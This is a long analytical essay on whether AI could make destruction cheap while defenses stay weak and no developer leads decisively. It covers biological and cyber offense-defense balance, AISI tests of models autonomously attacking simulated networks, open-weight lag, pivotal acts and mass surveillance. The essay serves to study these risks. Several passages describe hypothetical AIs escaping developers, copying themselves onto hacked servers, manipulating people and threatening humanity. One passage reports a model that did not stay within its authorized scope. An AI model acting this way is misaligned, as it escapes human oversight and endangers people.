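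Tabarrok's explanation also fits Bostrom's apocalyptic residual badly, since people who want to destroy civilization have nothing to defend afterwards. O'Keefe similarly argues that a hostile AI that no longer needed people could poison the air without having to protect itself from the poison. The genome figures are weak evidence too, because they concern reading DNA. An attacker has to make DNA, and the price of synthetic DNA has fallen far less.

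Encryption is a clear counterexample to the claim of stability, but there the balance shifted toward the defender. During the Second World War, the Allies read many German messages sent with the Enigma cipher machine, although they needed teams of mathematicians and purpose-built equipment to do it. Today anyone can download free encryption software that, as far as anyone knows, no government can break. Spies have to steal the key or trick the user instead.

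Online banking and shopping depend on this change. Without it, people would have put much less of their money and private life online, and might have lost about the same share of it to criminals. A steady rate of loss can therefore hide a large shift in the balance between attack and defense, because people expose only what they think they can protect. They can't limit their exposure to airborne threats in the same way.

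### Biology: attacks that copy themselves

A bomb or a nerve agent harms the people near it, so an attacker who wants a hundred times as many victims needs far more material. A contagious disease multiplies as it spreads. If nothing slowed it, an outbreak that doubled every three days would grow from the one case the attacker caused to a billion in about 90 days.

Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid one another. Still, a vaccine for a new disease has so far taken much longer than 90 days. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020, and Moderna finalized its vaccine design two days later. On 2 December, Britain became the first country to authorize a fully tested vaccine, when the official death toll was about 1.5 million. Testing and manufacturing accounted for nearly all the delay, so an AI that only designed vaccines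 faster would have saved a couple of days.

Slowing the spread of a disease gives people more time to respond. If they reduce contact enough to lengthen the doubling time from three days to six, growth from one case to a billion takes 180 days instead of 90.

Isolating the sick is sometimes enough by itself to stop an outbreak. Health workers contained the SARS outbreak of 2003 after about 8,000 cases, partly because patients were most infectious once they were obviously ill. COVID-19 often spread before people had symptoms, so isolating the sick did not stop it. The balance between attack and defense in biology therefore depends on the pathogen, and a skilled attacker might be able to choose one that favors offense.

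Respirators, air filters and ultraviolet lamps work against any airborne pathogen, so people can buy them before an attack instead of waiting for a vaccine. They don't have to stop every infection. If each case would otherwise infect *R* other people on average, an outbreak shrinks once protection prevents more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections, which is two-thirds when *R* is 3 and 90 per cent when *R* is 10.

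Suppose *R* is 3 and respirators prevent 80 per cent of infections among their wearers but do nothing for anyone else. If everyone wears one, each case infects 0.6 others and the outbreak dies out. If only 70 per cent do, each case infects about 1.3 others and the outbreak keeps growing, though more slowly.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a vaccine usually protects one point of attack, and nobody can prepare a vaccine for every possible pathogen. Cleaning the air protects a route that many pathogens share, so the defender has some hope of covering it completely, but it doesn't stop diseases that spread through food, water or insects. Otto and SammyDMartin also mention a vaccine that spreads from person to person, as the disease does, but they are unsure whether it would be legal or publicly accepted.

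Expert judgments about biology lean towards offense, but they rest on little evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Otto and SammyDMartin call biology "strongly offense dominant" in a table of ratings they describe as speculative.

COVID-19 is better evidence. The world took most of a year to produce a vaccine, which would be far too slow for a pathogen that spread as easily and killed a large share of its victims, even if people took much stricter precautions. This judgment applies to current defenses, and enough respirators and clean air could change it.

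### Computer security: two sides with the same tools

Defenders can redesign a computer network in ways that are impossible for the human body. Lohn collects nine arguments for an advantage on each side.

| Advantages of defenders | Advantages of attackers |
|---|---|
| They design the network | One success is enough |
| They can build systems that recover | They choose the victim |
| They can watch their own network | They choose the moment |
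| They can add resources where they need them | They choose the goal |
| Attackers must get through every defense | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders have to keep systems running reliably |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalation | Many defenders have the same weaknesses |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Some weaknesses affect whole connected systems |

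An attacker must get through every layer of defense but needs to succeed only once. If a network has five layers, and each stops half of the attacks that reach it, about 3 per cent of attacks get through. Somebody who attacks 100 such networks once each still has a 96 per cent chance of breaking into at least one.

A thief may be happy with any network he can break into, but somebody who wants to cause a catastrophe needs a particular network, such as one that controls dangerous equipment, or a great many networks at once. The number of ordinary break-ins is therefore a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. Lohn thinks cyberattacks are usually less directly disastrous than nuclear war or an engineered disease, but could in principle lead to disasters in almost any other field. He sees no single answer to whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and lists 44 ways he expects it to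 affect cyber conflict.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones to measure how well models carry out cyberattacks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in AISI's April 2026 tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

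AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives further results from May. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack involving industrial control systems that no model had completed before.

With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and the rise from three to six could be chance.

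These test ranges are also much easier targets than a defended network. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start. The network had no defenders or defensive software, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded from the April tests that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it had access, but it could not tell from them whether the model would succeed against good defenses. By May, AISI was planning ranges with active defenses.

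The speed at which AI's cyber capabilities improve may matter as much as their current level. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. At that rate, if an organization takes a year to replace an old system, the tasks that AI can handle will be about six times as long at the end of that year as at the start.

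These figures measure only attack. AISI notes that defenders also report significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. To tell whether attackers or defenders gain more, we would need to know how many serious flaws defenders find first, how quickly users install the fixes, and how many flaws attackers exploit in the meantime.

Finding a flaw before attackers do is often not enough to prevent an attack. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw that the WannaCry program later exploited. WannaCry spread that May and infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals, because their owners had not installed the patch. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can study it to find the flaw. AI may therefore improve security for a company that installs patches within hours, but increase the danger to a water utility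 that takes months.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats finding and repairing flaws as two investments. The defender chooses how fast to do each, and the attacker then decides whether an attack is worthwhile. In the model, attacks stop once the product of the two rates reaches a threshold, so faster repair can make up for slower searching. But if repair becomes cheaper, a defender minimizing total costs may repair faster and search less, leaving the product and the attacker's incentive unchanged. This reasoning suits criminals, who want a profit, much better than it suits people who would attack at any expense.

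### Legal limits and the weakest field

Defenders may also be less free than attackers to use their technology. Otto and SammyDMartin imagine a powerful defensive AI facing a hostile one. The hostile AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, steal money, and hire or manipulate people. The defensive AI's operators must obey the law. A security company's AI can do little outside its clients' computers. A police AI must wait for a crime and stay within its own country, and an army or secret service that uses one abroad risks starting a war.

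Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a related worry in 2022 that people may not trust a defensive AI enough to give it the freedom that an out-of-control AI would take without permission.

Law-abiding defenders also have advantages, because they can openly raise money, hire staff and work with the authorities. Obeying the law is a serious handicap when a defender has to disable an attacker's AI on somebody else's computers, but a slight one when the defender repairs software or filters air. Governments could relax the law, but the power to search or disable any suspicious computer would come close to the mass surveillance that a benign strategy must avoid. Herd commented on the essay that defenses of this kind might work against AGI but not against AI with truly superhuman strategy and invention, so he expects them to gain only months or years.

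Otto and SammyDMartin's "single domain theorem" is that an attacker needs to win in only one field, if that field is enough for a takeover. This is true almost by definition, so the disagreement is about which fields are enough. In their example, an AI escapes from its developers, persuades somebody to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, and threatens humanity. The AI would have to succeed in several fields in a row, and defenders could stop it at any step.

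The theorem applies more strongly when the attacker only wants to kill, because one pathogen might be enough. Suppose biology carries a 5 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe and four other fields carry 0.1 per cent each. The total is about 5.4 per cent a year, and perfect defenses in the other four fields would lower it only to 5 per cent. So whether defenses are weak enough for the dilemma to arise depends on the worst field, not the average. Biology is the worst field on present evidence, so better computer security would help mainly by keeping dangerous biological tools away from people who would use them.

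## Measuring the AI lead and how fast capabilities spread

The lead of the best AI developers can be measured in two ways. The leader's margin is the time its nearest rival needs to catch up. It determines whether a pivotal act is possible, in which one developer stops the rest so that widespread access matters less. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its availability to almost anyone. It determines how long society has to strengthen weak defenses.

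The leader's margin can be short while the diffusion lag is long, or the reverse. If two companies develop a dangerous capability in the same week and both guard it for three years, neither has a margin over the other, but everyone else has three years to build defenses. If one company is two years ahead and sells access to its model without effective safeguards, the diffusion lag is close to zero, even though no rival could build the model.

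### The leader's margin

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has held the top score the longest, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). More recent leaders have held it for less time. The table shows how long a rival company took to release a model that scored at least as high as each leader, based on Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

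| Leading model | Released | First rival model to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 |

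The uncertainty range around each of these scores is more than ten points wide, and less than one point separates GPT-5.3 Codex from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Still, it would be hard to argue from the scores for a lead of even half a year.

A company can be further ahead in one skill than it is overall. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026), writing for Epoch, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack) and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Yet GPT-5.5 completed the attack on AISI's simulated corporate network as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had a few weeks earlier. A leader planning a pivotal act would need to be well ahead in every skill the plan required.

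### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. They use this measure because nobody can observe when "almost anyone" gains a capability.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the world's best model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This standard is generous, because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average lag is six months. Epoch's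 previous analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on the public ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides a more recent measurement, based on a different index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

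When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by one day every day, as it always does until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The release-day figure matters more to people preparing defenses, because it shows how long they had before the newest abilities in the model became public.

The lag also depends on the skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the 32-step network attack, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models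 were 6 to 10 months behind.

AISI warns against inferring the lag in other capabilities from these results. This limitation matters most for biology, where defenses look weakest. It is also unclear whether open-weight models will reproduce the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Later tests give little sign that the gap in hacking ability is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, was six to seven months behind. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this does not show that the lag has grown since the summer. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

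The largest models with published parameters need expensive servers, but people can rent those servers. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A company that rents out the servers could notice a dangerous use and refuse it. Nobody can do that once the model runs on a home computer, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

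### Why cheaper computing helps both leaders and followers

Lower costs help leaders as well as followers, so they do not necessarily erode a lead. Pilz and colleagues distinguish between an access effect, in which a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, and a performance effect, in which a given budget buys a better model.

They write performance as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money a developer spends on computing for training. Better chips and better algorithms both raise *f*. In 2017, for example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5.

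If costs keep falling at that rate, a smaller developer spending $10 million can match the leader's current $1 billion model in about three and a half years. By then, $1 billion buys the leader a model that would cost $100 billion today, so the leader is as far ahead as before, even though the dangerous capability has spread. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best algorithms secret, which widens the gap.

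Measured lags are much shorter than three and a half years. One reason is that the best open-weight developers can afford large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of its very uncertain estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. The other reason is that everyone else can then download the finished model without paying to train one. While frontier training remains this expensive, the diffusion lag depends largely on whether a few well-funded companies choose to publish their models.

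### Models that stay inside the laboratory

All of these comparisons date a model from its release, which may come long after it first worked. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a new theoretical method for solving some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* reports that the company found the method using unreleased Claude models, and that it does not threaten current security systems.

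A capability's diffusion lag is the time a leader keeps a finished model private plus the time from that model's release until an open-weight model matches it. If the leader waits three months to release its model and the open-weight model comes out four months later, the lag is seven months, although comparing release dates gives only four. If the open-weight developer also waited a month before publishing, it was six months behind the leader in its ability to build such a model.

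Release dates understate the lead when the leader holds its models back longer than its followers do, and they leave out models that are never released. Estimates of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to correct, because both withhold models and outsiders don't know which has the better unreleased one.

### What a leader could do with a few months

Before attempting a pivotal act, a leader would have to confirm that its system could sabotage rival projects and would obey orders, and get the plan approved by executives or a government. The attack would then have to reach every serious rival, including secret projects, before any of them caught up. A lead of 14 to 103 days leaves very little time for all this, given that even four years of nuclear monopoly were not enough for the United States.

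A rival government that suspected a country of preparing such an attack would also have reason to hack the project or bomb its data centers before the system was ready.

The nuclear comparison has limits, because sabotage by computer might take hours, while a campaign against the Soviet Union would have been a major war. Pilz and colleagues also point out that a small performance advantage can bring disproportionate rewards when AI systems compete directly. A pivotal act is therefore unlikely to succeed with a lead of months, but it remains possible.

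If AI speeds up AI research, the same lead in months could mean a larger gap in ability. Suppose a leader is three months ahead when its systems start to make its research four times faster. During the next three months it makes a year's progress at the old pace. When its rival reaches the same point and speeds up too, the rival is still three months behind on the calendar, but the gap in ability is four times as large. If the leader could also use its systems to delay the rival, the gap would grow further.

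Export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, so they can widen the gap between American and Chinese developers, but they don't widen the gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For a pivotal act, the American lead over China is the relevant one only if the US government can direct the American companies or at least keep them from competing with one another. The controls affect the diffusion lag more directly, since Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models.

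Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes the effect of tighter American rules on renting chips in other Asian countries in late 2026. Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it had less computing power. The article suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, but it doesn't explain how it got that estimate, and Raschka measured a gap of only 93 days in December. The controls may take longer to affect released models, or Chinese companies may find ways around them. DeepSeek is already moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

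A developer can shrink a rival's lead without any new research through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a better one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 this way from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not reply to Axios. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. Anthropic has strengthened its defenses against it. A company can also withhold a model, which leaves outsiders no outputs to train on.

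Theft of a model's parameters would be more sudden. The thief would have the leader's model at once, even if the leader had never released it. If the thief also published the parameters, the diffusion lag would end that day.

Delaying work for safety also uses up the lead. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced in early December that work on its next model would start at least six weeks late so the company could first improve security and safety. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed. A leader can use its lead to make its own systems safer or to try to stop its rivals, but at present the lead is barely long enough for either.

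### The adaptation buffer

The diffusion lag gives everyone else time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. She argues that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Helen Toner*, she explains that society can use the time to build resilience against misuse.

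The idea implies a deadline. A defense must be in place before the diffusion lag ends. Let *L* be the lag, *D* the time needed to build and install the defense, and *H* the head start, meaning how long before the capability's first appearance the work begins. The condition is

*D* ≤ *L* + *H*

With a lag of four months, a defense that takes a year will be ready in time only if work starts at least eight months before any model has the capability. Defenders would have to act on a forecast and pay for protection against something no AI could yet do. Which defenses can be ready in time depends on the field.

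Withholding a model lengthens *L*, but only people who know about the model can use the extra time. If a laboratory discovers a dangerous capability and keeps it secret for three months, outside defenders start three months late. Withholding a model therefore helps much more if the laboratory tells the right people what the model can do.

A fix also has to be installed before it is "in place". Epoch AI lists a report from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 used fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

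The risk from missing the deadline depends on how likely catastrophes are without the defense. An eight-month delay adds a risk of about 0.7 per cent if the expected rate of catastrophes is 1 per cent a year, and about 49 per cent if the expected rate is one catastrophe a year.

Defenders also face a new deadline with each capability that needs its own defense. If one such capability appears every year and each defense arrives eight months late, people are exposed two-thirds of the time. Faster AI research makes this worse even if open-weight models stay four months behind. At four times the present pace, four months would bring as many new capabilities as sixteen months do now, while factories and hospitals might still need just as long to install the defenses.

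## Estimating how likely the three conditions are together

One reader of Herd's essay argued that the three conditions, in Herd's version, cannot all hold at once, which would leave nothing to estimate. Herd thinks that a pivotal act would be difficult while AI improves gradually, and that once many people own AGIs, the first to attack wins. The reader objected that an attacker who wants to stay on top must stop everyone else from building an AGI that could displace it, which is itself a pivotal act. So if attacking first brings lasting victory, a pivotal act must be feasible.

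### Destroying, preventing and controlling

Herd replied that a feasible act can still be difficult and bloody, and that the worst person might be the one to attempt it. A more complete answer is that destroying things, preventing rivals from building things and controlling people are separate abilities. Releasing a deadly pathogen does not help someone find a hidden data center, let alone govern the survivors. Prevention also has to succeed everywhere, for as long as anyone could build a dangerous system, whereas destruction has to succeed only once.

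The objection therefore doesn't apply to Bostrom's version of the dilemma. His attackers want to destroy and don't need to win, and a capability that would let a cult kill a billion people would not help an AI company shut down its competitors.

States can also have one ability without the others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of military advantage from AI. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overturn the nuclear balance and impose its will on all other states. A state with only subnuclear dominance could devastate a rival but would still have to fear retaliation.

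Fear can also lead a state to attack without expecting to rule afterwards. According to Bostrom, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis before the mid-1960s, when both superpowers acquired nuclear forces that could survive an attack. A successful strike would have disarmed one known enemy but would not have stopped other countries from building bombs later.

The third condition in Herd's version should instead say that nobody can stop all rivals without causing intolerable harm, because an attacker who accepts billions of deaths might be able to eliminate every rival even if a leader who wants to keep the world intact could not. But it can't be true that any of many AGI owners could seize lasting control with fairly little destruction by moving first while no leader could, since the leader could do it if the followers could.

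### Multiplying three estimates

The three conditions can all hold at once, but they affect one another. Weak computer security helps a leader hack into rival projects, and equally helps rivals steal the leader's model or sabotage its work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that threatens to give one country a monopoly, if necessary by attacking its data centers, and they think AI powers already face this threat. The spread of AI puts dangerous abilities in more hands but also makes it harder for anyone to get far ahead.

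The estimate therefore has to be a chain in which each step takes the earlier ones as given:

P(all three) = P(cheap destruction) × P(weak defense, given cheap destruction) × P(no decisive leader, given both)

An estimate also needs a specified field, period and level of harm. The cases below concern one field over the next ten years and use Bostrom's standard of devastation. Their inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

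| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap destruction | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Weak defense, given cheap destruction | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| No decisive leader, given both | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All three | 6% | 39% |

The high result is more than six times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 2.4. People who disagree only moderately about each input can therefore disagree widely about how likely the three conditions are together.

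For biology, the evidence on defenses and on the leaders' narrow margins supports values near the top of the range for the last two steps, at least for the next few years. Setting those at 0.7 and 0.8 gives a joint estimate between 17 and 39 per cent. The width of that range reflects the biggest uncertainty, which is whether AI will soon let many people make a weapon capable of killing a large part of humanity.

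The last step could change quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months. A state might then turn a modest lead into a decisive one. The same acceleration would bring forward the risk of biological and cyber attacks, so it would make easy destruction more likely and a world without a decisive leader less likely.

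Ignoring this link would distort the estimate. Suppose there is an even chance of such an acceleration within the decade. If it happens, cheap destruction has an 80 per cent chance of arriving, and the chance that nobody gains a decisive lead is 40 per cent. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 20 and 90 per cent. If the two outcomes are otherwise independent, the chance of cheap destruction without a decisive leader is 25 per cent. Multiplying their average probabilities, 50 and 65 per cent, would give 32.5 per cent. That is too high because cheap destruction has not arrived in most of the worlds without a decisive leader.

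### One vulnerable field is enough

Since an attacker can choose the weakest field, the estimate has to cover all of them. If each of three independent fields has a 10 per cent chance of meeting all the conditions, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9³ = 27 per cent

Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a strategy that relies on defense must work in every relevant field, which they call "a very strong requirement". In the example above, each of the three fields has a 90 per cent chance of staying safe, but the chance that all three do is 73 per cent. Barnett and Scher doubt that anyone can meet the requirement, mainly because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

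The fields are unlikely to be fully independent, since a decisive leader might be able to protect all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody has a decisive lead, and that without one, each field has a 20 per cent chance of combining cheap destruction with weak defense. Each field still has a 10 per cent chance of meeting all the conditions, but the chance that at least one does falls slightly, to 24 per cent. If all three fields depended on the same breakthrough, that chance would be only 10 per cent.

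A field belongs in this calculation only if an attack there could be catastrophic by itself, because an advantage in one kind of fighting rarely decides a whole war. Russia could choose among many ways to attack Ukraine in 2022 and still failed to conquer it quickly.

The list of fields will also grow, and defenses against today's dangers may do nothing against new ones. If each of the next ten generations of AI had an independent 5 per cent chance of making some new field vulnerable, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them did.

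### How long the conditions last

A vulnerable period can end. In April 1917, German submarines were sinking merchant ships so fast that Britain risked running short of food, but escorted convoys reduced the losses over the following months. Bostrom similarly describes a vulnerability as opening when a dangerous technology appears and closing when protection becomes affordable. If no protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable unless it loses the technology.

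The expected harm depends heavily on how long the conditions last. In the high case, they have a 39 per cent chance of arising. If the expected rate of catastrophes while they last is 5 per cent a year, and defenders close the gap after two years, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 4 per cent. If the gap stays open for thirty years, the chance is about 30 per cent.

Length also affects how likely the world is to be in this situation now. If a two-year period has a 39 per cent chance of occurring at some point in the next ten years, the chance of being in it at any given moment in that decade averages about 8 per cent. If the vulnerability were permanent, the chance of being in it would instead rise throughout the decade.

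### What informed authors think

Experts disagree widely even about a danger that has already passed. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by Lundgren, based on nuclear near misses, that puts the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union above 50%. He also cites the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the chance of war was always very low. Any estimate for weapons that don't exist yet deserves less confidence than either of these.

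Bostrom considers his hypothesis an open question and gives no probability for it. The hypothesis has no deadline, because it concerns what happens at some point if technology keeps developing. Someone can therefore consider it very likely and, without contradiction, give a low probability that what it predicts will happen in the next ten years.

Hanson's doubts concern the first step, cheap destruction. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he complains about missing data and adds two observations. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg reported in 2018 that he had found no strong trend in the damage small groups can do. The theoretical lethality of weapons rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar.

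Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough measure of how strong this record is as evidence. If an event has not occurred in *n* years, the rule puts the chance that it occurs in the next *m* years at *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). No technology has made mass destruction cheap in the 81 years since 1945, so the rule gives about an 11 per cent chance that one will in the next ten. Counting from 1800 instead gives about 4 per cent.

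Both figures are well below the 30 per cent in the low case, so an estimate of 30 or 70 per cent depends on specific evidence about AI and biology. Relying on that evidence seems reasonable to me, because the historical record comes from a time when expert advice was scarce.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic, especially about the second step, weak defense. Under the heading "AI Is Often Offense Dominant", they argue that attackers have large advantages in biology and against critical infrastructure. Power and water companies may leave software unpatched for years or even decades because they can't interrupt service, they depend on old programs, or the vendor no longer exists. Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser. Their argument therefore supports a high estimate for particular fields but doesn't show that AI favors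 attackers everywhere.

The two international reports are more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made with 95 to 100 per cent confidence, that AI will make cyberattacks more effective and efficient by 2027. The Centre also expects opportunities for defense, so the forecast doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI for defense may also speed up attacks, and that the balance between the two can shift "in sometimes unpredictable ways".

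Chan and colleagues expect the effect of faster AI progress to depend on the field. Attack and defense could keep pace with each other in largely digital work, but defenses could fall behind in biology.

They also give reasons to doubt that the last step, the absence of a decisive leader, will stay as likely as it is now. That depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Researchers measure this with a number called the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the value stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at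 today's pace.

But the estimates rest on limited data, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent the acceleration. Developers might also be unable to turn better software into control over their rivals, particularly if those rivals had nuclear weapons. These doubts justify assigning a substantial probability to nobody gaining a decisive lead, even if AI research speeds up.

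### Evidence that should change the estimate

The most useful observations are those that would look different depending on whether a condition holds. Several would be fairly easy to collect.

| Condition | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap destruction | Novices with current AI succeed at realistic laboratory work, or trained biologists gain a lot from it | Large trials with current models find little benefit for either group |
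| Weak defense | Attackers exploit new flaws faster than hospitals and utilities install fixes | Governments stock enough respirators for essential workers and clean the air in most shared buildings |
| No decisive leader | Open-weight models catch up faster, or thieves publish a leading model | One developer's margin grows from months to years, including in models it has not released |

Middle values of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.65 for the chain give a joint estimate of 18 per cent. Suppose researchers then test whether novices can do the relevant laboratory work with current AI. They put the probability of a clear benefit at 70 per cent if cheap destruction is coming within the decade and 10 per cent if it isn't. A clear benefit would raise the first input from 50 to 88 per cent and the joint estimate to 31 per cent. A clear failure would lower them to 25 and 9 per cent. One good trial could therefore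 settle more than a long argument about the history of weapons, if it were large enough to give a clear answer and left the other two inputs unchanged.

Evidence that AI is automating its own development is harder to use, because it raises one probability in the estimate and lowers another. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If such evidence raised the chance of cheap destruction from 50 to 70 per cent but lowered the chance of a leaderless world from 65 to 45 per cent, the joint estimate would barely change, from 18 to 17 per cent. The world would still be more dangerous, because the chance of cheap destruction with weak defenses would have risen from 28 to 39 per cent, and in more than half of those cases safety would depend on what a decisive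 leader chose to do.

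## What surveillance of whole populations would have to achieve

If destruction is easy, defenses are weak and the world has no leader, somebody has to catch attackers while they are still preparing. According to the dilemma's sixth premise, only surveillance of everyone could do this. Even that might fail, because attackers are so rare that a system able to find them would also accuse many innocent people.

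### The high-tech panopticon

In the system Bostrom describes, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The name is deliberately Orwellian. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software interprets them in real time, classifying the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects.

When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a monitoring station, where an officer watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest the few people who carry on after repeated warnings. Wearers may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, as most buildings and vehicles do.

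The software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until investigators need them. Both AI and people watch the officers. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymized clip, and the authorities get the original only if at least ten vote to investigate.

Bostrom supposes that the cost of surveillance might fall to about $140 per person per year, so that governments could watch the whole world for less than 1 per cent of its GDP. For 8.3 billion people, that would now come to about $1.16 trillion a year, which is still just under 1 per cent of world GDP (roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates).

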